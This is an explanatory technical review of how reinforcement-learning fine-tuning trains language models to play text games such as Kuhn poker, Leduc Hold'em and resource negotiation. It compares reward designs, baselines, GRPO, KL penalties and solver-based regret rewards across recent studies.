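# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models in multi-agent games: how rewards, opponents and training order shape play

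## Language models as game players: the background

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning in multi-agent games trains a language model further after its general training. The model plays poker, trades resources or haggles over a price with another player, a program scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make replies that led to good scores more likely. Some researchers want a better negotiator or card player, while others care little about the game and hope that reasoning habits learned in play will carry over to mathematics and science questions. Most of the work dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses open-weight models (ones anyone can download and modify) with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

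A language model playing a game is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible reply given the game so far. An episode is one complete game or match, from the deal to the final score.

### How a model plays a text game

The model receives the game only as text. *MEMO* (2026), a study of how to improve game prompts without changing the model's weights, reproduces the text a player sees at one point in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. The text gives the rules and the four action words, then the player's card (a queen), the opponent's move (a bet) and the two available actions, fold and call.

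A language model reads the game as text and replies with text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its reasoning in one marked block and its move in another, and only the move changes the state of the game. It treats the whole reply, which can run to 8,192 tokens (word fragments), as a single action. When part of the game is hidden, it also adds the earlier moves to each new prompt so the model has the history it needs to decide.

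The environment is the program that holds the true state of the game. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of text games with a common interface. The collection had 74 games by the time of publication, and much of this research draws on it. Every game runs in the same loop. The environment names the player to move and supplies that player's observation, the model turns the observation into an action, and the environment applies the action and reports whether the game is over. When the game ends, the environment returns a reward for each player. According to the TextArena documentation, every game should also validate moves and have separate routines for an invalid move, a win and a draw.

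Before training, games in the SPIRAL system lasted 1.69 moves on average, and no game of tic-tac-toe can end properly in fewer than five. Most of them presumably ended when a move failed validation because it was illegal or unreadable, so part of what a model learns early on is how to take a turn. Guertler and colleagues similarly note that their rankings mix skill at the game with a grasp of its rules and format. Some reasoning models, for example, gave away their own cards or roles during play.

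Prompt wording also affects results. *MEMO* compares five Kuhn poker prompts that present the same rules in different settings, including a gladiator's arena, a spy mission and a friendly game night. Model rankings often reversed between prompts, so a high win rate under a single prompt is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this during training by changing each game's surface details, such as the marks and coordinates of a board, in every episode while keeping the underlying game the same.

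### Copying games and learning from results

There are two ways to teach such a player. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate recorded play. Each record pairs a game state with an expert's reasoning and move, and training makes the model more likely to produce the same reasoning and move from that state. Liu and colleagues built a set of records by having Qwen3-32B, a larger open-weight model, play against itself and keeping 25,000 winning games.

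Reinforcement learning does not need records of expert play. The model plays a game, and the environment returns +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with zero for every turn before the last. A policy-gradient formula then uses this outcome reward to change the probability of the moves the model made.

When luck affects the result, a model that imitates winning games can learn poor reasoning. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who holds the king wins any showdown, however poor the reasoning behind the bet. A dataset of winning games contains many such hands. Reinforcement learning also rewards lucky wins, but better moves win more often over thousands of episodes, and the model can learn from moves that no expert tried. However, the model receives only one number for a whole match and learns little if it always loses. Several studies therefore use imitation, through supervised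 fine-tuning (SFT), as a warm start for reinforcement learning.

### Zero-sum games, general-sum games and equilibrium

A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum because every chip one player wins comes from the other.

In a general-sum game, the total gain depends on what the players do. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, study haggling over a single item. The buyer has a reservation price *b*, the most they will pay, and the seller has a reservation price *s*, the least they will accept. A deal at price *p* gives the buyer *b − p* and the seller *p − s*. If they make no deal, both get zero. When *b* is 100 and *s* is 60, a deal at any price in between creates a joint gain of 40, and the price determines how they split it. If the two values are reversed,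 no price suits both, and sensible players make no deal.

The haggling game also has imperfect information, in the broad sense that each player lacks a fact relevant to the decision. Neither side sees the other's reservation price, so neither knows whether a worthwhile deal exists. (Economists usually say "incomplete information" when the hidden fact is a player's preferences.) In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, both players can see the full state of the game on the board.

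Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate the remaining concepts. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent. Here, it is to always play paper, which on average wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter. If a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, paper earns an average of 0.25 points per round.

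A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time at equilibrium, and the value of the game is zero. A strategy's exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent can win beyond the equilibrium value. The rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 0.25. The player who always answers with paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who notices can always play scissors.

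That last figure matters for training because training against one fixed opponent rewards the best response to that opponent, which may be far easier to beat than the opponent's own strategy. A model's win rate can therefore rise during training even as the model becomes easier for other opponents to beat.

Equilibrium is a less useful target outside zero-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In a bargaining game, by contrast, two players might simultaneously claim shares of two dollars, with both getting nothing if their claims exceed the total. Any pair of positive claims that adds up to exactly two dollars is an equilibrium, whether the split is even or $1.90 and $0.10, so a player needs something beyond the equilibrium concept to choose which one to aim for.

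### The rules of Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn devised Kuhn poker in 1950 as a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, ranked in that order from lowest to highest. Each of the two players antes one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays out of play. The first player may check (pass) or bet one chip.

- After a bet, the opponent folds and loses the ante, or calls by adding a chip, and the higher card takes the pot.
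- After a check, the opponent may also check, which leads to a showdown for the antes alone, or bet. The first player then folds or calls.

A hand therefore moves one chip from loser to winner if nobody calls a bet, and two chips if somebody does.

The game is small, but it requires bluffing. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet will beat a jack and lose to a king, so folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins or loses 2. If *q* is the chance that the bettor holds the jack, calling and folding are equally good when 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = −1, which gives *q* = 1/4. To make them equally good, the bettor should bluff with the jack once for every three bets with the king. A player who always bets with the king should therefore bluff with the jack a third of the time. A player with the queen should call an opening bet one time in three, because if they always folded, the opponent would do better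 to bluff with every jack. When both players follow equilibrium strategies, the first player still loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because they have to act first.

Language models usually play Kuhn poker as a short match instead of a single hand. The TextArena prompt in *MEMO* sets three rounds, with a new ante and a new card each time, and the player with the most chips at the end wins. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) prints excerpts from a five-round match. Under a win-or-loss reward, ending one chip ahead counts the same as ending six ahead, so the game differs slightly from the one Kuhn solved.

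### The rules of Simple Negotiation

Simple Negotiation is TextArena's two-player trading game. Each player starts with a stock of five resources and a private value for a unit of each. In the prompt that *MEMO* reproduces, the player holds the following:

| Resource | Quantity | Value per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Wood | 15 | 11 | 165 |
| Sheep | 18 | 18 | 324 |
| Brick | 12 | 27 | 324 |
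| Ore | 22 | 38 | 836 |

The stock is worth 1,733 to this player, whose stated task is to increase that value through trade. On each turn, a player can talk freely and make an offer stating what they would give and what they want in return. The other player accepts or denies it, and denial is the default. The game lasts ten turns. Details differ a little between studies. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses the same five resources, Liu and colleagues list gold instead of ore, and Feng and colleagues describe a version with only wood and gold.

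Both players can gain from a trade because they value the goods differently. Suppose the player above gives three sheep for three bricks. By their own values, they give up 54 and receive 81, a gain of 27. If the opponent values a sheep at 22 and a brick at 20, the opponent gains 6. The trade is therefore general-sum when considered as an exchange of goods.

The training reward still makes the trading game zero-sum. SPIRAL gives the two players opposite scores, and in the trading template that Li and colleagues built from the SPIRAL game, the winner is the player whose stock has grown more, measured by that player's own values. If the trade of sheep for bricks is the only thing that happens, both players end up richer, but one scores +1 and the other −1. The player who gained 6 would have scored better by refusing to trade. "Negotiation" in these studies therefore often means a contest over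 who profits more, and a model that is good at it may not be good at finding deals that serve both sides.

### From backgammon programs to trained language models

Programs were learning games from their results before language models existed. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network, learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. Poker solvers instead approached an equilibrium by simulating enormous numbers of hands and tracking how much each untried action would have earned. By 2015, Bowling and colleagues had essentially solved the two-player limit form of Texas hold'em this way. None of these programs used language, but in 2017 Lewis and colleagues presented a network that negotiates in English over how to divide a pool of books, hats and balls. Softmax's *Negotiation Games*, a recent version for AI players, illustrates the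 design. The pool is worth exactly 10 points to each side, but the two sides' values for individual items differ and are private, so some split is nearly always better than an even one. Cicero, which Meta's researchers presented in 2022, combined a language model with a separate planner that worked out the moves, and it reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals.

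The newer studies drop the separate planner. One network reads the rules, reasons, talks and picks the move, and reinforcement learning changes that network directly. DeepSeek-R1 had shown by early 2025 that automatically checked answers in mathematics and code could train a language model's reasoning. A finished game also supplies a score automatically, and nobody has to write problems and answers. The training is also online, meaning that each new batch of games is played with the model's current weights. An earlier system, SPAG, was trained offline on previously collected games of Adversarial Taboo, a word game. In SPIRAL, many copies of the model play in parallel while a central program updates the weights. The same model plays both sides, so the opponent changes as the learner does.

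TD-Gammon's network could only play backgammon, but an update that makes a language model bluff better also changes the weights it uses to solve equations. Finding out whether this helps or harms the model's other abilities requires experiments, which take a lot of compute. A SPIRAL run with a 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs, which partly explains why the evidence comes from small models.

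The table shows the designs of four of the main studies. A comparable study, *Breaking the Impasse*, also trains by self-play on wins, draws and losses, but uses three conversational games: Negotiation, a two-dollar bargaining game, and Don't Say It, in which each player tries to lure the other into saying a secret word.

| Study | Model | Games | Reward | Training opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
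| Liu and colleagues | Chiefly Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base; also Llama and other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, Simple Negotiation | Win, draw or loss | Itself; fixed Mistral and Gemini models in comparison runs |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The same three | Win, draw or loss, adjusted by GPT-4's grades for the reasoning | Itself |
| Li and colleagues | Chiefly Qwen3-4B-Base | 29 families of board, betting and trading games, 26 of them written by a language model | Win, draw or loss | Itself, after imitation of Qwen3-32B |
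| Bergemann and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Price bargaining with private reservation prices | Outcome of the negotiation, with no explicit penalty for a deal at a loss | A fixed frontier model, after imitation of recorded self-play |

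## From a finished game to a weight update

When a game ends, the training program holds every prompt the model received, every reply it wrote and a result for each seat (a player's position, such as first or second to move). From this record it computes a gradient, a list of numbers stating how much to raise or lower each weight. Liu and colleagues use REINFORCE, a formula that Ronald Williams published in 1992. With one model in both seats, it reads:

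gradient = average over games of [ *R*₁ × Σ ∇ log π(*y* | *s*, seat 1) + *R*₂ × Σ ∇ log π(*y* | *s*, seat 2) ]

Here π(*y* | *s*, seat 1) is the probability that the model writes reply *y* in game state *s* when it sits in seat 1. ∇ is the change in weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and each sum covers all the replies from one seat. *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two seats' results, with *R*₂ = −*R*₁ in a zero-sum game. The update makes all of the winner's replies more likely and all of the loser's less likely, and both changes apply to the same weights. An optimizer then moves the weights a small distance along the gradient, and the model plays the next batch of games. A SPIRAL run repeats this cycle 400 times.

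The result of a game is a poor measure of any single reply. If the first player in Kuhn poker bets with a king and the second player folds a jack, the results in chips are +1 and −1, so the update makes the fold less likely even though it was the right move. Calling would have lost 2 chips, so over many hands the updates reduce the probability of calling more than that of folding, and the model learns to fold. But a single batch contains few comparisons between the two moves.

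Self-play adds to the noise because the opponent changes too. For example, if a player opens by bluffing with a jack and the opponent calls only with a king, the bluff wins 1 chip half the time and loses 2 chips otherwise, an average loss of 0.5 chips. Checking with the jack loses 1 chip, so bluffing is better. Once the opponent learns to call with queens as well, the same bluff always loses 2 chips. Results from a few updates ago can therefore be a poor guide to what a move is worth now.

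### Three baselines

Training programs reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline *b*, an estimate of the expected result, and using the advantage *R* − *b* in place of *R*. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. Making some replies likelier makes others less likely, so the effect of a constant *b* cancels out on average. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that this works only if the baseline does not depend on the reply it helps to judge. Under suitable conditions, the expected reward is the baseline that gives the least noise. Estimating it well takes a second network or repeated attempts at the same task, and *BASIS* (2026) points out that both require more computation.

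Each seat needs its own baseline in a zero-sum game, because the average result over both seats is always zero and a shared baseline would subtract nothing.

Suppose the model plays four Kuhn poker matches in the first seat, with the same cards dealt each time. The cards are good, and it wins the first three matches and loses the fourth. Before these matches, its average result in the first seat was −0.1.

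SPIRAL's method, role-conditioned advantage estimation, keeps a moving average *b* of results for every combination of game and seat. After each game, the program sets *b* to 0.95*b* + 0.05*R* and computes the advantage as *R* − *b*. An old result loses 5% of its weight with each new game, so the average mostly reflects the last few dozen games and can follow a changing opponent. Updating *b* before subtracting it includes each result in its own baseline, but this only multiplies every advantage by 0.95, which is harmless.

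GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) instead compares a group of parallel attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is (*R* − mean) / standard deviation, with both statistics computed over the group. Bergemann and colleagues form each group from eight negotiations over the same item with the same reservation prices. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. For example, if the model wins seven of eight games, each win has an advantage of 0.38 and the loss has one of −2.65. If all eight games score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

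Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, group whole games that share a random seed, the number that fixes the environment's chance events. For turn *t* of game *k* in a group of *K* games, the advantage is

*A*(*k*, *t*) = *G*(*k*, *t*) − [sum of *G*(*m*, *t*) over the other games *m*] / (*K* − 1)

where *G* is the reward from turn *t* onward, with later rewards discounted. The table applies all three methods to the four poker matches, with a single reward at the end and no discounting.

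| Match | Result | Moving average | GRPO | Mean of the other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.00 |

With the moving average, each win counts about as much as the loss, so the model gets credit for its good cards. This luck evens out over many deals, but it adds noise to each update. The two group methods compare the model only with itself on the same cards, so wins count for less and the loss counts for more. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, its advantages would be exactly three quarters of those in the last column.

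Replaying the game from every turn would be more exact, but Piche and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation. Each prompt contains all the previous turns, so the number of distinct prompts grows quickly, and each would need several replies. Sharing a seed requires only complete games. But the comparison becomes less exact later in the game, because the players' choices lead to different situations even when the chance events are the same. The comparison also requires the other games to have reached the same turn, which they always do because every game lasts ten rounds.

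A moving average works less well when a run includes hundreds of games and visits each only a few times. Li and colleagues therefore combine two estimates. The first is the average result of the other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch. The second is a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and the seat. They fit the predictor to earlier batches, so it can produce an estimate even for a game the model has never played. In their main runs, the model plays each sampled game five times, and they weight the two estimates equally.

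For a group average to work as a baseline, the games must also be independent. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat the participants in a single conversation as the parallel attempts. These participants jointly determine the outcome, so their average is not a valid GRPO baseline. In a two-player contest, for example, the group would always consist of one winner and one loser. Jiang, Shi and colleagues instead train a second network to predict results.

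### Credit for a whole game or a single turn

SPIRAL gives the same advantage to every reply a player makes in a game. If a player wins a ten-turn negotiation despite a foolish offer in the third turn, training makes that offer more likely, along with the player's other replies. Jiang and colleagues saw this problem in Werewolf, a social deduction game in which one team always wins, even if everyone plays badly. Their models sometimes repeated the game's instructions or mixed languages, and these turns could still get credit for a win. They had GPT-5 check each turn, and any turn that failed the check got a reward of zero.

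Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, calculate a separate advantage for each turn. They trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players receive +1 for each card played correctly. For turn *k*, the program adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game. It then subtracts the average of all such sums for the same game and seat:

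*A*(*k*) = *R*(*k*) − mean(*R*), where *R*(*k*) = *r*(*k*) + *r*(*k* + 1) + … + *r*(*K*)

If a player's four turns earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, the sums from each turn onward are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting their average, 1, gives advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1. A turn gets no credit for earlier rewards, which it could not have caused. However, the same average is subtracted from every sum, so late turns tend to get lower advantages because less reward remains.

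The order of normalizing and adding rewards matters. The original version of GRPO for step-level rewards normalizes each reward and then adds them. Suppose a batch contains two wins, one in three turns and one in six, each with a reward of 1 at the end. The average reward per turn is 2/9. Subtracting it from every turn before adding gives the opening move an advantage of 1/3 in the short game and −1/3 in the long one (before any division by the standard deviation), although both games were won. Adding first gives every turn a sum of 1, so subtracting the average leaves an advantage of zero, which is correct because the results were equal.

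When the only reward comes at the end, *R*(*k*) is the same for every turn, so the method gives a single advantage for the whole game. This is nearly the case in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, where only small rewards for format and brevity distinguish the turns. The method should therefore help most in Hanabi, and one comparison fits this. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on all three games with SPIRAL's estimator instead of their own, it scored 24.9 instead of 54.3 in Mini Hanabi, where optimal play scores 100, but slightly higher in Kuhn poker (42.1 against 40.1). However, when they trained a model on Mini Hanabi alone, removing only the turn-level part of their method lowered its score just from 55.6 to 53.2. Turn-level credit alone therefore probably does not explain the large gap.

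### Thinking collapse and vanishing advantages

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with plain REINFORCE, without role-conditioned baselines. Its reasoning traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, which the researchers call thinking collapse, and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, traces stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the average rose from 40% to 47%.

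The paper is inconsistent about when the collapse happened. Its introduction says that models abandon reasoning after 200 steps, but the results section puts the collapse within the first 100. According to an appendix, mathematics scores dropped from 35% to 12% at around step 150, and the gradient spiked erratically before falling to almost zero after step 200. The collapse may have been gradual, with each step count marking a different symptom.

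Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients, but the experiment does not show why noise would shorten the model's reasoning. The comparison does show that separate baselines matter, since a shared baseline would have been zero and made no difference. Yet training without separate baselines does not always cause a collapse. When Yuan and colleagues pooled the two seats, their Kuhn poker model's score in the first seat fell only from 79.0 to 75.4. They had started from a model that could already reason well and used a strong penalty for moving away from it, whereas SPIRAL used no such penalty. Either difference could have prevented a collapse.

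A baseline can also leave almost no learning signal when results are predictable. If the second player nearly always loses, the moving average for that seat approaches −1, and the advantage of another loss approaches zero. *Breaking the Impasse* reports this problem in conversational games, where self-play settled into nearly identical matches with predictable results. In Negotiation, the training reward and the length of games increased as expected, but the win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model fell.

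The paper's remedy, DEPT, tracks a fast and a slow moving average for each seat. When the two averages agree and nearly all matches end the same way, DEPT gradually replaces the usual baseline. It uses the highest value the fast average has reached as the baseline for common results, and the lowest for rare ones. For example, if the second seat's average has ranged from −0.9 to 0.2 and is now −0.9, a loss would normally have an advantage of −0.1. At full strength, DEPT makes that −1.2, while a rare win keeps its advantage of 1.9, so losses again push the model strongly to change how it plays in that seat.

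This baseline depends on the result of the game it is applied to, so it changes the average gradient. DEPT is designed to favor variety over the expected result. In Negotiation, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DEPT won an average of 32% of games against three commercial models, compared with 17% for one trained with SPIRAL's method.

### Limits on how far the model moves

Clipping is one of two methods that stop an update from changing the model too much. The program compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model played the game. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, clipping removes the incentive to raise its probability further. A similar limit applies to decreases. These limits matter because a batch of games becomes less representative of the model as the weights change.

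The second device, the KL penalty, limits how far the model moves in total from its starting point. The program keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and subtracts β × KL from the training objective. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models distribute probability over the next token. Piche and colleagues estimate it for each token as *r* − 1 − log *r*, where *r* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and 0.19 when the token has become twice as likely. The penalty helps to keep the model's language readable, since a reward for winning doesn't depend on style. It also discourages the model from learning a strategy that differs greatly from its original play.

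Studies use different values for the penalty coefficient β. Liu and colleagues set it to 0, Yuan and colleagues to 0.2, and Bergemann and colleagues to 0.05 for their 8-billion-parameter model and 0.005 for their 14-billion-parameter model. Piche and colleagues used 0 or 0.001, depending on the game. The values are not directly comparable because the studies scale rewards differently. A small penalty does not guarantee stability, since some of Piche and colleagues' runs still drifted into language that broke the required format.

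### Games that outgrow the context window

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit is its context window, and a long game can exceed it. In Bergemann and colleagues' haggling game, the instructions take about 2,500 tokens and each round adds about 1,100, so a negotiation reaches the training limit of 13,312 tokens after about ten rounds. At the start of training, 3.2% of negotiations exceeded this limit. Discarding them would have biased the training data toward short negotiations.

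The program instead ends such a negotiation with an artificial decision to quit and a reward of zero. GRPO still needs a token whose probability it can adjust, so the program records a padding token, a filler symbol that the model practically never writes. An earlier version recorded a double quotation mark. Because a failed negotiation has a negative advantage, the model learned to avoid quotation marks in long conversations. Lowering the probability of a padding token doesn't harm the model's writing in this way.

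Bergemann and colleagues also argue that the effect is negligible because a reward of zero is close to the group's average. This seems doubtful, since their reward includes points for valid commands, which an ordinary negotiation should earn easily. A zero also lowers the average that the other negotiations are compared with. If seven negotiations earn the same positive reward and the eighth overflows, each of the seven gets an advantage of 0.38 just for finishing in time. The padding token prevents direct damage, but the group comparison still rewards brevity, which may be one reason overflows became rarer during training.

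## Poker: rewarding wins, chips or low regret

Suppose that a player in a single hand of Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet. The opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability *b*. The two cards are equally likely before the bet, so after it the opponent holds the jack with probability *b*/(1 + *b*) and the king with probability 1/(1 + *b*). Calling wins 2 chips from the jack and loses 2 to the king, for an average of

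2*b*/(1 + *b*) − 2/(1 + *b*) = 2(*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*)

chips. Folding loses 1 chip, so the two are equal at *b* = 1/3, the equilibrium rate of bluffing. A player who wants chips should fold to an opponent who bluffs less often and call one who bluffs more often.

Now suppose the reward is +1 for winning the hand and −1 for losing it, however many chips change hands. Folding with the queen still scores −1, but calling scores an average of (*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*), which is higher unless the opponent never bluffs, when the two are equal. If *b* is 0.2, for example, calling scores −0.67, so this reward favors calling even though calling loses an average of 1.33 chips and folding loses only 1.

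Bluffing loses its value too. A bluff earns chips by making a better hand fold, and players with better hands now have no reason to fold. Bluffing with a jack doesn't hurt the player either, because checking loses the hand anyway. With good play on both sides, the higher card always wins, and the first player's average loss of 1/18 of a chip disappears. A model trained this way also wouldn't learn to fold a jack to a bet, since folding and calling both score −1 every time.

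### Matches of several hands

This problem is smaller in the short matches that language models usually play, because losing 1 chip instead of 2 can decide who ends with more. But how much a chip matters depends on the score. The table shows the choices of a player who holds the queen and faces a bet in the last hand. The lead is the net number of chips the player has already won from the opponent.

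| Lead before the last hand | Fold | Call and win | Call and lose | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Win | Win | Draw | Fold |
| 1 | Draw | Win | Loss | Fold, unless the opponent bluffs with every jack |
| 0 | Loss | Win | Loss | Call |
| −1 | Loss | Win | Loss | Call |
| −2 | Loss | Draw | Loss | Call |

The chip player's threshold of 1/3 appears nowhere in the table. Earlier hands are less extreme. Let *W*(1) and *W*(2) be the expected match result for a player who leads by one or two chips after the current hand. If the score is level, folding the queen is worth −*W*(1) and calling is worth *W*(2)(*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*). These are equal at

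*b* = [*W*(2) − *W*(1)] / [*W*(2) + *W*(1)]

In the last hand, any lead wins the match, so *W*(1) and *W*(2) are both 1 and the threshold is zero. In the hand before that, *W*(2) is still 1, because a player who leads by two can check and fold through the last hand and lose only one chip. A lead of one is worth 1/3 if both sides play the last hand well. The threshold is therefore 1/2, and the player should fold more readily than a chip player would. Early in a long match, a second chip is worth about as much as the first, so the threshold returns to about 1/3.

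Liu and colleagues reward only the match result in Kuhn poker, but the model still counts chips in the reasoning excerpts they print. In one, it holds a jack, works out that calling would lose 2 chips and folding 1, and prefers to fold. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the win rate of Qwen3-4B-Base against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 21.5% to 48.5%. But a random policy won 31.3%, so some of that gain probably came from learning to make legal moves. Match win rate is also a poor measure of whether the model bluffs and calls at the right frequencies.

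The win-or-loss reward still has practical advantages. It puts every game on the same scale, and one huge pot cannot dominate an update.

### Regret as a step-level reward

A chip reward would restore the value of folding, but it would still give one noisy number for a whole hand. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding each step with a signal from a poker solver in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*

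The solver uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). It plays the game against itself many times and keeps a running total for every action in every situation. In round *t*, it compares what action *a* would have earned with what its current mix of actions earns, and adds the difference to the total:

*r*ₜ(*a*) = *r*ₜ₋₁(*a*) + *u*(*a*) − *u*(current mix)

Here *u* is the expected payoff, and the total *r* is the action's cumulative regret. A high value is good, since it marks an action that the solver should have played more often. The language model's reward for choosing *a* compares this regret with the regrets of all the legal actions:

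reward(*a*) = [*r*(*a*) − mean of *r*] / standard deviation of *r*

For example, if raising, calling and folding have regrets of 6, 3 and −9, their rewards are 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. The reward does not depend on the opponent's hidden card, so a correct fold earns a positive reward even though it loses the hand.

The formula has two weaknesses. When only two actions are legal, as is always the case in Kuhn poker, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference between them. The scores also come from a finished solver and stay fixed during training, so the model does best by always choosing the highest-scoring action, even though equilibrium play often requires a mixture, such as calling an opening bet with the queen one time in three.

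### Outcome reward and regret reward compared

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em. Leduc has six cards (three ranks in two suits) and a second round of betting after the dealer reveals a shared card. Two of the three trained versions began by imitating about 5,000 decisions made by CFR+, a faster form of CFR. GPT-5-mini wrote the reasoning for each decision.

Each version then played 100 single-hand games against every opponent. The opponents were four conventional game-playing programs, including CFR+, and four untrained language models. The table shows the chips won per 100 games.

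| Training | Kuhn, average | Kuhn, against CFR+ | Leduc, average | Leduc, against CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −28.8 | −36.0 | −47.9 | −68.5 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | +10.7 | −14.0 | −72.6 | −103.5 |
| Regret reward alone | +4.1 | −5.0 | −23.6 | −55.0 |
| Imitation, then regret reward | +17.1 | −2.0 | −9.8 | −34.0 |

The trained versions' averages include games against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while the untrained model's own average does not. Excluding those games lowers the trained averages by up to eight chips but does not change the ranking.

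Every kind of training helped in Kuhn poker, but in Leduc the model trained on outcomes played worse than before and lost 18 chips to the untrained model. The model trained on regret alone won 2.5 chips from GPT-4.1-mini in Leduc, whereas the untrained model lost 59.5, so starting with imitation seems useful but not essential. Dai and colleagues write that regret training without imitation brought no improvement in Leduc. They cite a loss of 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini, but in their results table that is the result for the model trained on outcomes.

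The models in this comparison also differ in their training opponents. The outcome-reward model trained in self-play, against a copy of itself that the researchers refreshed at intervals, while the regret-reward models trained against an opponent that moved at random. The opponent probably matters less for the regret reward, because the solver supplies the scores and the opponent only affects which situations come up. Still, the poor Leduc result could come from self-play as well as from the reward. It could also come from the imitation stage, since the comparison includes no model trained by imitation alone.

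It is also unclear which outcome reward produced these results. Dai and colleagues describe one that gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and another that gives the chips won or lost as a fraction of the starting stack. If they used the first, the Kuhn calculation above applies, and the reward gave the model little incentive to fold. Heavy losses in Leduc would be consistent with calling too often, but the paper gives no folding rates to check this.

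In Kuhn poker, the same fault could go unnoticed. Calling and folding with the queen are equally good against an equilibrium opponent, so a player who always calls with it loses no more against CFR+.

### How much is luck

One hundred hands of poker is a small sample. A hand of Kuhn poker moves 1 or 2 chips, so the standard deviation of its result (the typical size of a chance swing) is probably about 1.4 chips. The standard deviation is then about 14 chips for the total over 100 independent hands, about 5 for the average of those totals over eight opponents, and about 7 for the difference between two such averages.

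By this estimate, the Kuhn gains of 33 to 46 chips over the untrained model are far too large to be luck, but the 6.4-chip gap between the outcome and regret rewards after imitation could easily be chance.

A player wins or loses between 1 and 14 chips on each Leduc hand. If the standard deviation is 4 chips per hand, it is 40 for a match-up and about 20 for the difference between two averages. The 63-chip gap between the two models that began with imitation is then probably real. The 24-chip improvement from regret training alone might be due to chance, and so might the 14-chip gap between regret training alone and imitation plus regret.

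These figures are rough. The 100 games consist of 50 deals that each side plays from both seats, which cancels some of the luck of the cards. But the same deals recur against different opponents, so the eight results are not fully independent. A second training run with the same settings might also produce a different model.

### What the reasoning scores add

Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini grade samples of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2 on whether it rested on game theory instead of rules of thumb, whether its facts were correct, and whether the final action followed from it. The last grade measures what they call the "knowing–doing gap". In one example, GPT-4o held a king and a ten, concluded that calling was optimal, and then folded.

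In Leduc, imitation followed by outcome training raised the first grade from 0.95 to 1.89, close to the maximum, but the resulting model lost the most chips. Regret training alone left the grade at 0.94 but probably improved play. The expert style therefore seems to come from the imitated examples, and it is a poor guide to how well a model plays. Similarly, in *Poker Arena*, a 2026 tournament for frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and took 14 first places but ranked only fifth of seven on the average of nine reasoning scores.

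Combining imitation and regret narrowed the gap between reasoning and action, raising the score from 1.68 to 1.86. The score for factual accuracy remained much lower, rising from 0.86 to 1.06. In one game, the trained model named calling as the solver's best action, although the prompt showed that this was not a legal move. Rewarding the right action cannot fix such errors directly, because a model can choose the right action for a wrong reason and still be rewarded.

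### Learning to call a solver

Dai and colleagues' second system, ToolPoker, lets the model consult a solver during play. The model describes its situation in a query, and the tool returns the solver's action together with quantities such as the chance of winning the hand. After imitating 5,000 examples of this procedure, the model trains with the reward

*R* = *R*(answer) + α₁ × *R*(format) + α₂ × *R*(tool)

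The answer term is +1 if the model's action matches the solver's and −1 otherwise. The format term rewards a properly structured reply, the tool term is the fraction of tool calls that succeed, and the two α values are weights.

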